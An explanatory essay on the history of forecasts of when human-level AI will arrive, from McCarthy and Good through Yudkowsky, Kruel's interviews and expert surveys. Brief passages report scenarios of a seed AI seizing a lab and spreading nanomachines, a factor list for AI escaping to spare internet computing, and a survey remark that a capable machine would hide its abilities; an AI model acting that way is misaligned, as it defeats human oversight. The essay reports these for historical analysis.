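# When human-level AI will arrive: the spread of early estimates and the claim that it could take one month or fifty years

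## What does it mean to say that human-level AI could take one month or fifty years?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Computer scientists began trying to build it in the 1950s, and people have disagreed ever since about when it will arrive. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that, according to a history of AI forecasts by Muehlhauser (2016).

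The question of when human-level AI will arrive spread beyond AI research when some people began to warn that such machines could endanger humanity and others began to doubt the warning. Their estimates ranged from a few years to several centuries. Some gave only a range so wide that it hardly seems like an answer, such as "one month or fifty years." No known document shows who first used those exact words, but versions with other numbers can be traced.

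### What is supposed to arrive

The most common name for the goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many writers use the term to mean human-level AI, but the companies trying to build AGI describe it differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) collects three descriptions: Microsoft describes AI that matches people at all tasks, Google describes AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI describes "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet Google's description years before it met Microsoft's. Google researchers acknowledge in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that people often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system.

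Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers this term and says transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for a hired worker in half of all jobs, weighted by wages. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also distinguishes AGI, which concerns mental abilities, from "Replacement AI", which does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work.

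*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no fixed human level for a machine to equal, because people differ in schooling, culture and the tools they can use. This is a fair objection to a theory of intelligence, but it matters less for a forecast, because a forecaster can stipulate the comparison. Muehlhauser (2016) did this in a companion study of AI timelines. The machine must do 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, at least as well as the median person paid to do each one. It may have up to six months of training per job and may cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

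Each of those numbers can be adjusted. Someone who cares about unemployment might ask when AI will be able to do 70% of occupations at the same cost as human workers. Someone who fears losing control of AI might ask when it will match the top tenth of workers in just a few jobs, such as AI research and computer security, at any price. These two kinds of AI could arrive decades apart.

Two people can agree about the pace of progress and still give very different dates for human-level AI because they define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in one large survey of experts, the middle estimate was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", a survey term close to human-level AI, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". This 69-year gap is longer than the range from one month to fifty years, and in the survey a year earlier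 the gap was 104 years.

### Timelines, medians and intervals

A timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level. Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates. Here is an invented example:

| Time from now | Chance that human-level AI has arrived by then |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% |
| 10 years | 25% |
| 20 years | 50% |
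| 40 years | 75% |
| 60 years | 90% |

This forecaster's median is 20 years, meaning they think human-level AI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The 80% interval runs from 5 to 60 years, leaving a 10% chance that it arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never.

The median in this example is 20 years, but the chance that human-level AI arrives between years 19 and 21 is only about 4%, if the probability is spread evenly between the rows. People often mistake a median for a prediction that it will arrive in that year. A second forecaster could have the same median and an 80% interval of 15 to 30 years. That forecaster claims to know far more about the arrival date, which you couldn't tell from the median alone.

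Surveys sometimes collect forecasts in this form. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the most-cited AI scientists who replied, the median answers for the three probabilities were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Their mean answer for 90% was 2168, almost a century after the median, because some respondents gave very distant dates. Forecasters tend to quote medians for this reason.

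### Three readings of the claim

The phrase "one month or fifty years" gives two lengths of time but no probabilities. Listeners have to supply the probabilities, and they can do so in at least three ways.

The speaker may only mean that nothing we know rules out either one month or fifty years. This is a weak claim, because the invented forecaster above could make it honestly while giving the coming month a chance of well under 1%, and so could someone who thought the chance was one in a million. It still has some use against a person who is certain that human-level AI is close or far away.

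The speaker may instead mean an interval with a probability attached. If it is an 80% interval with 10% left on each side, the speaker gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within the month, which is a startling belief. Published intervals of this kind have less extreme ends. In 2016, Muehlhauser gave 10 to 120 years as a 70% interval and called it unstable and uncertain. He wrote in the same conclusion that we know "very little" about timelines, so he evidently did not think ignorance prevents anyone from stating an interval, though it does make the interval wide.

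The last possibility is that the claim is a refusal to forecast. In that case the numbers are a figure of speech, and it would be a mistake to use them in calculations. Such a refusal need not be reassuring. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disclaims any special knowledge of the timing but urges humanity to react soon, because it is unclear how much more warning there will be.

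A listener can usually find out what the speaker meant by asking for the odds that human-level AI arrives within five years. Someone who meant only that both dates are possible can give odds, perhaps very long ones. Someone who meant an 80% interval has already committed to odds of at least one in ten. Someone who was declining to make a forecast will probably decline to give odds as well.

### McCarthy's five or 500 years

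The closest documented statement to the claim comes from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and founded Stanford's AI project in 1963. In slides for a talk dated 23 March 2004, McCarthy (2004) asked when we will get human-level AI and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

McCarthy had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that anyone could predict the date from a trend. Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had made computing power fairly predictable, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seemed to McCarthy to be claiming something similar for AI performance. In his slides, McCarthy answered this idea with a single "No". He gave the same answer to suggestions that the next thousandfold gain in computer speed, bigger neural networks, or more entries in Cyc, a hand-built database of everyday facts, would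 be enough. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

McCarthy's paper *From Here to Human-Level AI* uses an old physics problem to show what he thought was missing from AI. A student has to find the height of a building using a barometer. The expected method is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but the student could also drop the barometer and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. The AI programs of the time worked only with facts their designers had picked out, so they could not have produced the janitor solution. Faster machines would not fix this. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if people had known how to program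 them. On that view, the wait depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and nobody can say when those will come.

The record is a little mixed on which of the three readings fits McCarthy. Muehlhauser traced the range back to a 1977 article, in which McCarthy said the job required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take five to 500 years. That sounds like an interval. In *The Singularity*, a conversation on the website Edge, Kurzweil predicted that by 2030 machines would be as convincing in an interview as a human being. McCarthy's response, in *The Reality Club* (2002), sounded more like a refusal to forecast, because he objected to putting any date on it. But he then repeated his two numbers and said he doubted it would take the full 500 years, which is itself a small forecast. In 2007 he left the numbers out and wrote that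 nobody could predict the date, because most researchers believed that new ideas were needed.

Overall, the range seems best read as a refusal to forecast. That would also explain why McCarthy gave the same range, five to 500 years, in 2004 as in 1977. This is only a hint, because a forecaster who had learned nothing in those 27 years might also repeat an old range.

People sometimes credit similar words to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, but the attribution is wrong, or at least secondhand. According to Muehlhauser, a 1981 article has Minsky quoting McCarthy as saying "four to 400 years", and Minsky again named McCarthy as the source in an interview published in 1997. Minsky endorsed the remark as a summary of what he called realism. Asked for his own timeline in an undated interview on Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's website, he gave a very different answer, "Between 100 and 500 years",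 which leaves out the near end of McCarthy's range.

### Arrival and takeoff

A more famous Minsky quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, in which the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. A few months later it would reach genius level, and a few months after that its powers would be incalculable. Minsky denied having said this, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is almost worthless as evidence of what Minsky believed, but it separates two periods that are easy to confuse, the years until human-level AI arrives and the months from then until something far beyond it.

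The LessWrong forum's entry *AI Takeoff* describes takeoff as the passage from some threshold, often human level, to a superintelligence able to control the fate of civilisation. In a "soft" takeoff, this lasts years or decades. Someone who says that progress "could take a month" may mean either the wait for human-level AI or the takeoff that follows. A person can consistently believe that human-level AI is fifty years away and that superintelligence would follow it within a month. McCarthy would not date the arrival of human-level AI, but he said in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that an AI might bootstrap itself to higher and higher intelligence by thinking about AI. He added that the field had not reached the level at which this could begin.

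The boundary between the two periods is blurry because machines do not improve evenly. Muehlhauser points out that by the time a machine matches people at the last occupation on a list, it will probably be vastly better than people at many of the others. So some of the progress that one person counts as takeoff will have happened before what another counts as arrival.

Tom Davidson starts measuring even earlier. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He warns that these numbers are still in flux. They cover only the period leading up to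 human-level AI, and the full report, hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), treats the step from there to superintelligence separately. His 10% chance of a takeoff within three months is therefore not an estimate of how soon takeoff would start, or of how long superintelligence would take once human-level AI existed.

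## What dates did the first people to warn about AI risk give?

The idea that superintelligence could follow soon after human-level AI goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good published an argument for it. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarked that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

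### Good's estimates

Good dated the explosion several times, and Muehlhauser tracked down the originals.

| Written in | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | in 13 to 30 years, so 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | a machine that people could educate like a child and then ask to design its successor | 1978 |
| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond the cleverest person at all intellectual activities | more likely than not by the end of the century |
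| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

In 1959, Good guessed that human-level AI would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, if it arrived within a hundred years at all, which he thought more likely than not. His estimate was unusually careful because it separated whether human-level AI would arrive from when. He was also far more confident about the timing than McCarthy, who later gave a range of "five to 500 years".

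Good based the 1978 date on an argument from evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but our ancestors had human form for only about the last million. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a baby would multiply the cost, and getting from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a little more. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and offered the date "for what it is worth".

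Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved from about 1979 to 1994. He therefore placed the explosion further away in 1970 (24 years) than in 1959 (about 20 years), although the later date was for a more impressive machine.

### Vinge and Bostrom on computing power

Vinge presented his paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, so that his deadline would stay fixed, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

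Vinge's range was for the Singularity, which to him meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any route. AI was one route, but large computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI. His range is therefore not quite a forecast of human-level AI, although people often compare it with such forecasts.

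Vinge based the dates largely on the steady growth of computing power. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computer hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. That is almost the same as Vinge's range. But Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If Moravec's later dates were right, those machines would arrive well after 2030. Vinge's range therefore leaves less time for software than his argument seems to require, unless one of the other routes succeeded first.

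He also said that the Singularity might never happen. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe. If so, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak, and hardware progress might level off before computers became powerful enough. Vinge gave no probability for this, and "I'll be surprised" isn't a probability either, so it is hard to say how likely he thought it was that his range was wrong. In the notes for a July 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, he repeated the same dates and called the Singularity the most likely outcome for the relatively near future, short of a catastrophe.

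The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same kind of argument in much more detail in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which outlined a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the 21st century. His definition of superintelligence covered wisdom and social skills as well as scientific ability.

Bostrom started by estimating how much computing the brain does. It has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, of perhaps 5 bits each. Multiplying these gives roughly 10^17 operations per second. Moravec had reached a much lower figure, 10^14, by working out how much computing it takes to do the job of the retina and scaling up to the whole brain.

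The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 could do 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching Moravec's figure of 10^14 would take about six doublings, and reaching the higher figure of 10^17 would take about sixteen. Bostrom assumed one doubling every 12 to 18 months, so he expected the best supercomputers to reach the first figure between 2004 and 2008 and the second between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for access to such machines.

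For software he relied on neuroscience. Researchers could copy the brain's basic principles once they understood its learning rules and initial structure. He gave "a wild guess" that this would take fifteen years, or until about 2012. Superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI, because AIs would help to build better AIs. Even without new software, faster chips would make existing AIs think faster.

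Bostrom kept adding postscripts to the paper. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, which meant hardware had reached the lower estimate on schedule, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he explained that he had chosen the words "the case for" deliberately, and that one could also outline a case against. He gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, the date a reader might have taken from the 1998 abstract as a prediction.

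He still thought people should take the earlier dates seriously. In a later paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom considered human-level AI instead of superintelligence and argued that it "might well appear within the next half century". Human-level AI is easier to achieve and he gave a later date for it, but he again did not say that it would probably arrive by then.

Vinge's and Bostrom's forecasts were not independent, because both drew on Moravec's estimates of the brain and assumed that computing power would keep growing much as it had. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in a larger collection of published AI forecasts. About 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, from a "tight-knit group of futurists" that emerged in the 1990s, or from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

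### Yudkowsky's target dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, gave some of the earliest dates. Many survive in the archive of Extropians, a mailing list for people with high hopes for technology. In September 1999 someone on the list asked where he had got the figure of 2020. Yudkowsky answered that AI researchers would take until then "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005.

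On 18 October 1999, Yudkowsky posted his "hoped-for timeline" in a thread titled *The next 100 months*. In it, nothing much happens until 2007. He explained later that day that he meant no new technology before then would be big enough to disturb the world order. Then, on 8 January 2008, the Singularity Institute gets to use the planet's spare computing power for one day to run a "seed AI", an AI that can improve its own design. At 9 in the morning the AI begins rewriting itself wholesale. By 10 it controls a small nanotechnology lab in the institute's basement, and by 11 its microscopic machines are spreading through the atmosphere. The Singularity arrives across the whole planet at 2 in the afternoon.

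The story, in which takeoff lasts five hours, is better evidence of how he thought takeoff would go than of when he thought AI would arrive. He was describing what he hoped for, and the thread's title had already set the period. A hundred months from October 1999 ends in February 2008, so he may have picked January 2008 mainly because it fit that period.

Less than three months later, on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document on how to bring about the Singularity. The target date was now 2010, "assuming we get started soon". An appendix explained why 2010 was the target and why 2005 would be better.

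These dates are plans as much as forecasts. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "project" a date for the Singularity but had a "target date". He wanted 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He added that the Singularity Institute would like to finish in about 2008. Dates like these reflect both what the builder intends and how long the work takes, and we can't separate the two here because nobody had built a seed AI before.

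### From 2035 to 2008

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the list, recalled that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. He asked what had changed.

In his reply of 17 January, Yudkowsky (2001) told Fehlinger not to count on escaping the mortgage, because the range of dates still went up to 2020. But 2025 now seemed to him "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date. He gave four reasons.

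Most importantly, Yudkowsky believed he had worked out how to build the seed AI himself. He had once imagined the whole human race networking its computers to build it together, as the last step in a long accumulation of expertise. Now he thought he could do it on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers, though nobody had tested his design. In the same discussion, he said that before work could start, the institute had to get tax-exempt status, produce a design detailed enough for engineers to follow, raise the money to hire them, and hire them.

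He had also lowered his estimate of how much computing power human-level intelligence requires. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky argued that the brain makes up for this slowness by using huge numbers of them at once, mainly to do in parallel what a fast processor could do in sequence. Even a spreadsheet would need massive parallel power to run on a 200-hertz chip. By this argument, a fast computer needs far less raw power than a count of neurons and synapses suggests, and he cut his estimate by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

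If the date depends on hardware and computing power doubles every 18 months, needing 1,000 times less computing power brings the date forward by about 15 years, and needing 10,000 times less brings it forward by about 20. So this one argument about neurons could account for more than half of the 27-year shift from 2035 to 2008. Such dates depend heavily on how much of the brain's parallel activity a serial computer could replace, which nobody knew.

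The third reason was that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. Cognitive science, the spread of ideas about the Singularity, and commercial AI outside his institute had also outpaced his expectations, to a lesser extent.

Yudkowsky's last reason for the shift was that he was asking himself a different question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked how soon he would have to do things to get them done before the Singularity. These questions call for different dates even if your beliefs about AI stay the same. The first calls for a date by which the Singularity will almost certainly have happened, and the second for the date when it starts to become a real possibility. Someone whose probabilities never changed could honestly answer 2035 to the first and 2008 to the second. We can't tell how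 much of Yudkowsky's shift came from this, but some of it may not have been a change of mind.

### How a guess became a range

A year later another member asked whether the estimate had changed again. On 22 January 2002, Yudkowsky answered that it was now 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015".

He later explained that his "real guess" had been around 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved the dates outward until it no longer seemed very likely that the Singularity would come before or after them. He moved the start three years earlier and the end five years later, which widened the range from seven years to fifteen.

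He was right to widen the range, but a range made this way still depends heavily on the guess it starts from. Moving the ends outward allows for being a few years off, but does little to allow for his basic assumptions being wrong, for instance if the design for a seed AI doesn't work. Someone who had started from the decades of failed attempts to build human-level AI would hardly have ended the range at 2020. "Very likely" is also vague, since it could leave a 20% chance of a later arrival or only a 2% chance.

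A listener could not have known any of this. "2005 to 2020" sounds uncertain, and it is less certain than "2008", but it still means that the Singularity would probably arrive within 18 years.

The ends of the range also match the two dates in his September 1999 post, where 2005 was the date he wanted and 2020 was the date he expected without him. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the range partly reflects his earlier contrast between his project succeeding and everyone else progressing slowly.

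### Longer timelines

Yudkowsky eventually told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The January 2002 post came three weeks after that cutoff, but by the time he explained how he had made the range, he was already describing it as something he used to say. These dates shouldn't be used as his current opinion, though they can still be counted in his record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* does count them, and calls that record "at best fairly mixed".

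By 2011 the Singularity Institute had become much more cautious in writing about dates. Muehlhauser, who was working on the subject with Anna Salamon, posted parts of a draft on LessWrong for comment. They began the part about timing with "We do not know what it takes to build a digital intelligence." They added that most people are overconfident when they estimate probabilities, with weather forecasters a rare exception, and that anyone with a gut feeling about the date was probably wrong.

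They still thought forecasting was worthwhile. Uncertainty, they wrote, "is not a 'get out of prediction free' card", because people have to decide whether to save for retirement or to spend money on AI safety, and those decisions depend partly on when AI arrives. So they looked for ways to estimate the date without relying on anyone's intuition.

One of these was a deliberately simple model in which a weighted coin is tossed each year to decide whether human-level AI arrives, and we don't know the weighting. Muehlhauser and Salamon counted about 60 years of AI research without success. If the chance had been 10% a year, the probability of 60 failures in a row would have been 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. If it had been 1% a year, the probability would have been about 55%, and if it had been one in a million, almost 100%. The failures are strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but they hardly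 help to decide between 1% and one in a million.

This model gives a rough way to look at "one month or fifty years". At a constant 1% a year, the chance of arrival is about one in 1,200 in the coming month and about 40% within fifty years. At one in a million a year, the chance within fifty years is only one in 20,000. The model's obvious weakness is its assumption that progress never makes success more likely.

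Muehlhauser and Salamon also considered hardware trends, scanning and copying a human brain, tracking how many human abilities machines had matched, and measuring progress per unit of research effort. They illustrated the last method with a man digging a ten-kilometre ditch at 100 metres a day. He would need 100 days alone, but fewer if 20 more diggers joined him. Similarly, a forecast based on progress per year will be wrong if the amount of research changes.

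They thought it would be misguided to be 90% confident that AI would succeed in the coming decade, and also wrong to be 90% confident that it would not arrive by the end of the century. A huge variety of forecasts fits between those limits. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, a second version, said that human-level AI might come this century and that an intelligence explosion might follow shortly afterwards. They kept the explosion described in Good's articles and Yudkowsky's story but no longer tied it to a particular year.

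Some people who worried about AI did not move towards later dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, belonged to a group of younger AGI researchers who tended to expect success within decades, during their own careers. People who choose to work on AGI are likely to think it is achievable, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

In a LessWrong discussion in 2013, Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, put his median for roughly human-level AI near the end of the century, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress. He meant AI that could do almost anything a person can. When Yudkowsky asked for an exact year, Shulman averaged several of his recent estimates and got 2083, though he warned that the figure was not very stable.

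Shulman argued that AI had already benefited from some 60 years of rapidly improving hardware, and that this improvement would probably slow down. Big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation did not seem to be coming any faster than before. Extrapolating those trends suggested that machines would need decades to match humans even on many tasks that fall far short of general intelligence.

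Yudkowsky was astonished, because he had assumed that the institute's core researchers roughly agreed about the date. He called Shulman's median "enormously optimistic", since a later arrival would leave more time to prepare. His own median was by then about 2035, about 45 years earlier than Shulman's. In 2001 he had dismissed that date as ridiculously far off. Neither man thought he could narrow the date to a single decade.

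Shulman's concern was consistent with his estimate. A median of 2083 leaves a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives earlier, and a child born in 2013 would be 70 by then. But the date affected what seemed worth doing first. Yudkowsky wrote that if he believed Shulman's estimate, he would give a huge sigh of relief, put almost all his current time and money into an organisation that taught people to reason better, and write much more about engineered diseases and global warming. He might still work on making AI safe, but he would be writing mostly for his successors.

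## Did critics of AI risk expect it later?

Whether people worried about AI does not necessarily show how soon they expected it. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum printed a "Who's Who in the Singularity" that gave Nick Bostrom a green label, meaning "true believer, thinks it will happen within 30 years". The label combined how seriously he took superintelligence with when he expected it. Bostrom pointed out that the magazine had also quoted, correctly, his estimate of less than 50% by 2033.

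### Kruel's interviews

From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed researchers a list of questions about AI and published their answers on LessWrong as *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, named after his username there. He told the researchers that he was neither a journalist nor an academic. He interviewed 37 experts, according to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines.

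Kruel asked them to assume "beneficial political and economic development" and no global catastrophe that halted progress. He then asked by what years they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI that could do science, mathematics, engineering and programming about as well as people, or better. The AI could be better at some of these than at others. Some interviewees got an earlier, vaguer version of the question, about "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Twenty people gave all three years, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

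He also asked how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI", meaning an AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved to be safe. Most of the experts seem to have found extinction from this cause implausible. Yet their median date of 2035 matches the one Yudkowsky gave in 2013, so they roughly agreed with him about the timing despite disagreeing about the danger.

People answering the extinction question were told to suppose that the dangerous AI already existed. Someone who thinks AI is 200 years away should therefore give the same answer as someone who thinks it is 20 years away, if they agree about what it would do. If people took the question literally, a low answer reflects what they thought the AI would do, not when they expected it to arrive.

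Here are three people who answered in numbers:

| | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Chance that human-level AI becomes vastly superhuman within five years | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski, PhD student in computer science | 2017, 2027, 2062 | near zero, or 90% if it gains more processing power | about 0.1% |
| Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 90% | 0.01% this century |
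| Michael Littman, professor of computer science | 2050, 2062, 2112 | 1% | "epsilon", meaning almost zero |

Demski warned that his dates were "unstable under reflection, at a factor of about 2". He had doubled and halved them in the few minutes he spent thinking about the question, so his median wait of 15 years could have been as short as about 7 or as long as 30. He still thought it rational to give significant probability both to arrival within ten years and to a wait of fifty years or more. This range is similar to "one month or fifty years", but Demski attached probabilities to it.

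To estimate the risk of extinction, he listed five conditions that would together make it quite likely: the AI has long-term goals of its own, nobody has socialised it, it works out how to use spare computing power on the internet, its goals imply human extinction, and it has no equally capable peers. He multiplied rough probabilities for these, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, to get 0.00045, and rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other routes to disaster. He didn't entirely trust this number either, since every added condition makes the product smaller, and he wondered whether he had found so many because he had been looking for them.

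Nilsson reworded the question about dates to ask when AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 50% chance that such an AI would become vastly superhuman within days, a faster takeoff than many people worried about AI expected. But he considered terrorists with nuclear weapons a greater risk this century than AI. His low estimate of the risk from AI may partly reflect his definition, since a machine that is excellent at most jobs need not have goals of its own.

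In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman denied that intelligence could be "turbocharged by introspection", because a machine has to try things out in the world to learn what works. He was tired of hearing people ask, after every robot demonstration, whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He had once run a similar survey among his colleagues at Princeton and thought such surveys revealed more about "the mental state of researchers" than about the future.

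Other answers were blunter. Pat Hayes, another AI researcher, put the chance of extinction at "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer thought humans were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if "our robot masters" decided to keep some of them around.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works on self-improving AI, is harder to classify because he accepted much of what worried people believed but carried on with his research. Asked how likely badly done AI was to wipe us out, he answered, "Low for the next few months." In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also said that at some point in the next few decades an AI was likely to improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, and that attempts to ensure that all AIs were provably friendly "seem doomed".

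At least one person was less worried because human-level AI seemed far off. David Plaisted, a computer scientist, was surprised that people were not more concerned about AI, but said the problems seemed so difficult that he was not worried for now. He declined to guess a date.

Shane Legg of DeepMind was worried about AI and expected it soon. He gave Kruel a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and later told TIME that he had made this prediction long before the interview. He also told TIME he used to bring up the risks of AGI to see how people reacted, when many found the subject "completely bonkers". Still, his answer about extinction was cautious. *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* (Shead 2017) reports that Legg thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would play a part, but that it made a big difference whether this happened within a year of human-level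 AI or within a million years.

Kruel's sample has obvious problems. Most of the people he wrote to had not replied when he counted partway through, and Minsky, the first person he contacted, never replied. Of the 27 interviewees who gave enough detail about dates, AI Impacts classified ten as AGI researchers, so a sample with more ordinary computer scientists might well have had a later median.

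### The AGI-09 survey

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed a group with even more AGI enthusiasts, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations. All but four were actively doing AI research.

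The participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, solving problems as well as an American third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) lists the median dates for the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When some participants asked how long the test would last, the researchers encouraged them to imagine an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

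They disagreed about which milestone would come first. One thought that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass the test would also have to hide its superior abilities. Another thought that better language software might pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

Baum and colleagues then asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typo, some participants saw $1 billion instead. The estimated dates moved by only a few years. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) give some of the reasons in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine article about the survey. Many participants thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several even expected so much money to slow the work down by drawing researchers into administration. They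 were probably sincere, since they had a lot to gain from more funding.

This is close to McCarthy's view that AI was waiting for new ideas. But McCarthy concluded that nobody could predict the date, while most of the AGI-09 participants expected human-level AI within decades. People who believe new ideas are the bottleneck can still expect it soon if they think those ideas are close, and people who attend an AGI conference often have a promising idea of their own.

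AI Impacts considers the participants "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. One of the researchers, Ben Goertzel, had founded the conference series. AI@50, a 2006 conference, was attended mostly by academics who did not work on AGI. In a poll there, 41% expected computers to take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". Goertzel and colleagues wrote that this poll broadly agreed with their own results. That is hard to accept, even allowing for the more demanding question at AI@50.

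The AGI-09 participants were much more divided about the danger of AGI than about whether it was coming. Baum and colleagues asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 put the probability above 60% in all three cases. A bad outcome need not mean extinction, so these estimates can't be compared directly with the ones Kruel collected. But they show that people who expected AGI fairly soon differed in how worried they were.

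Two other polls give a rough check on how much the choice of group mattered. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists medians of 2040 for people at AGI conferences and 2048 for people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled people at a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom studied threats to humanity's survival. The median for the 35 who replied was 2050, 15 years later than the median for Kruel's mostly unworried experts. We don't know how worried those 35 were, but these polls show no sign that people close to the subject of AI risk gave especially early dates.

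### Hanson's many small advances

Robin Hanson, an economist who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, expected AI to take a long time. In 2012 he attended a conference on probability in AI. He guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and Hanson concluded that at least a century probably remained.

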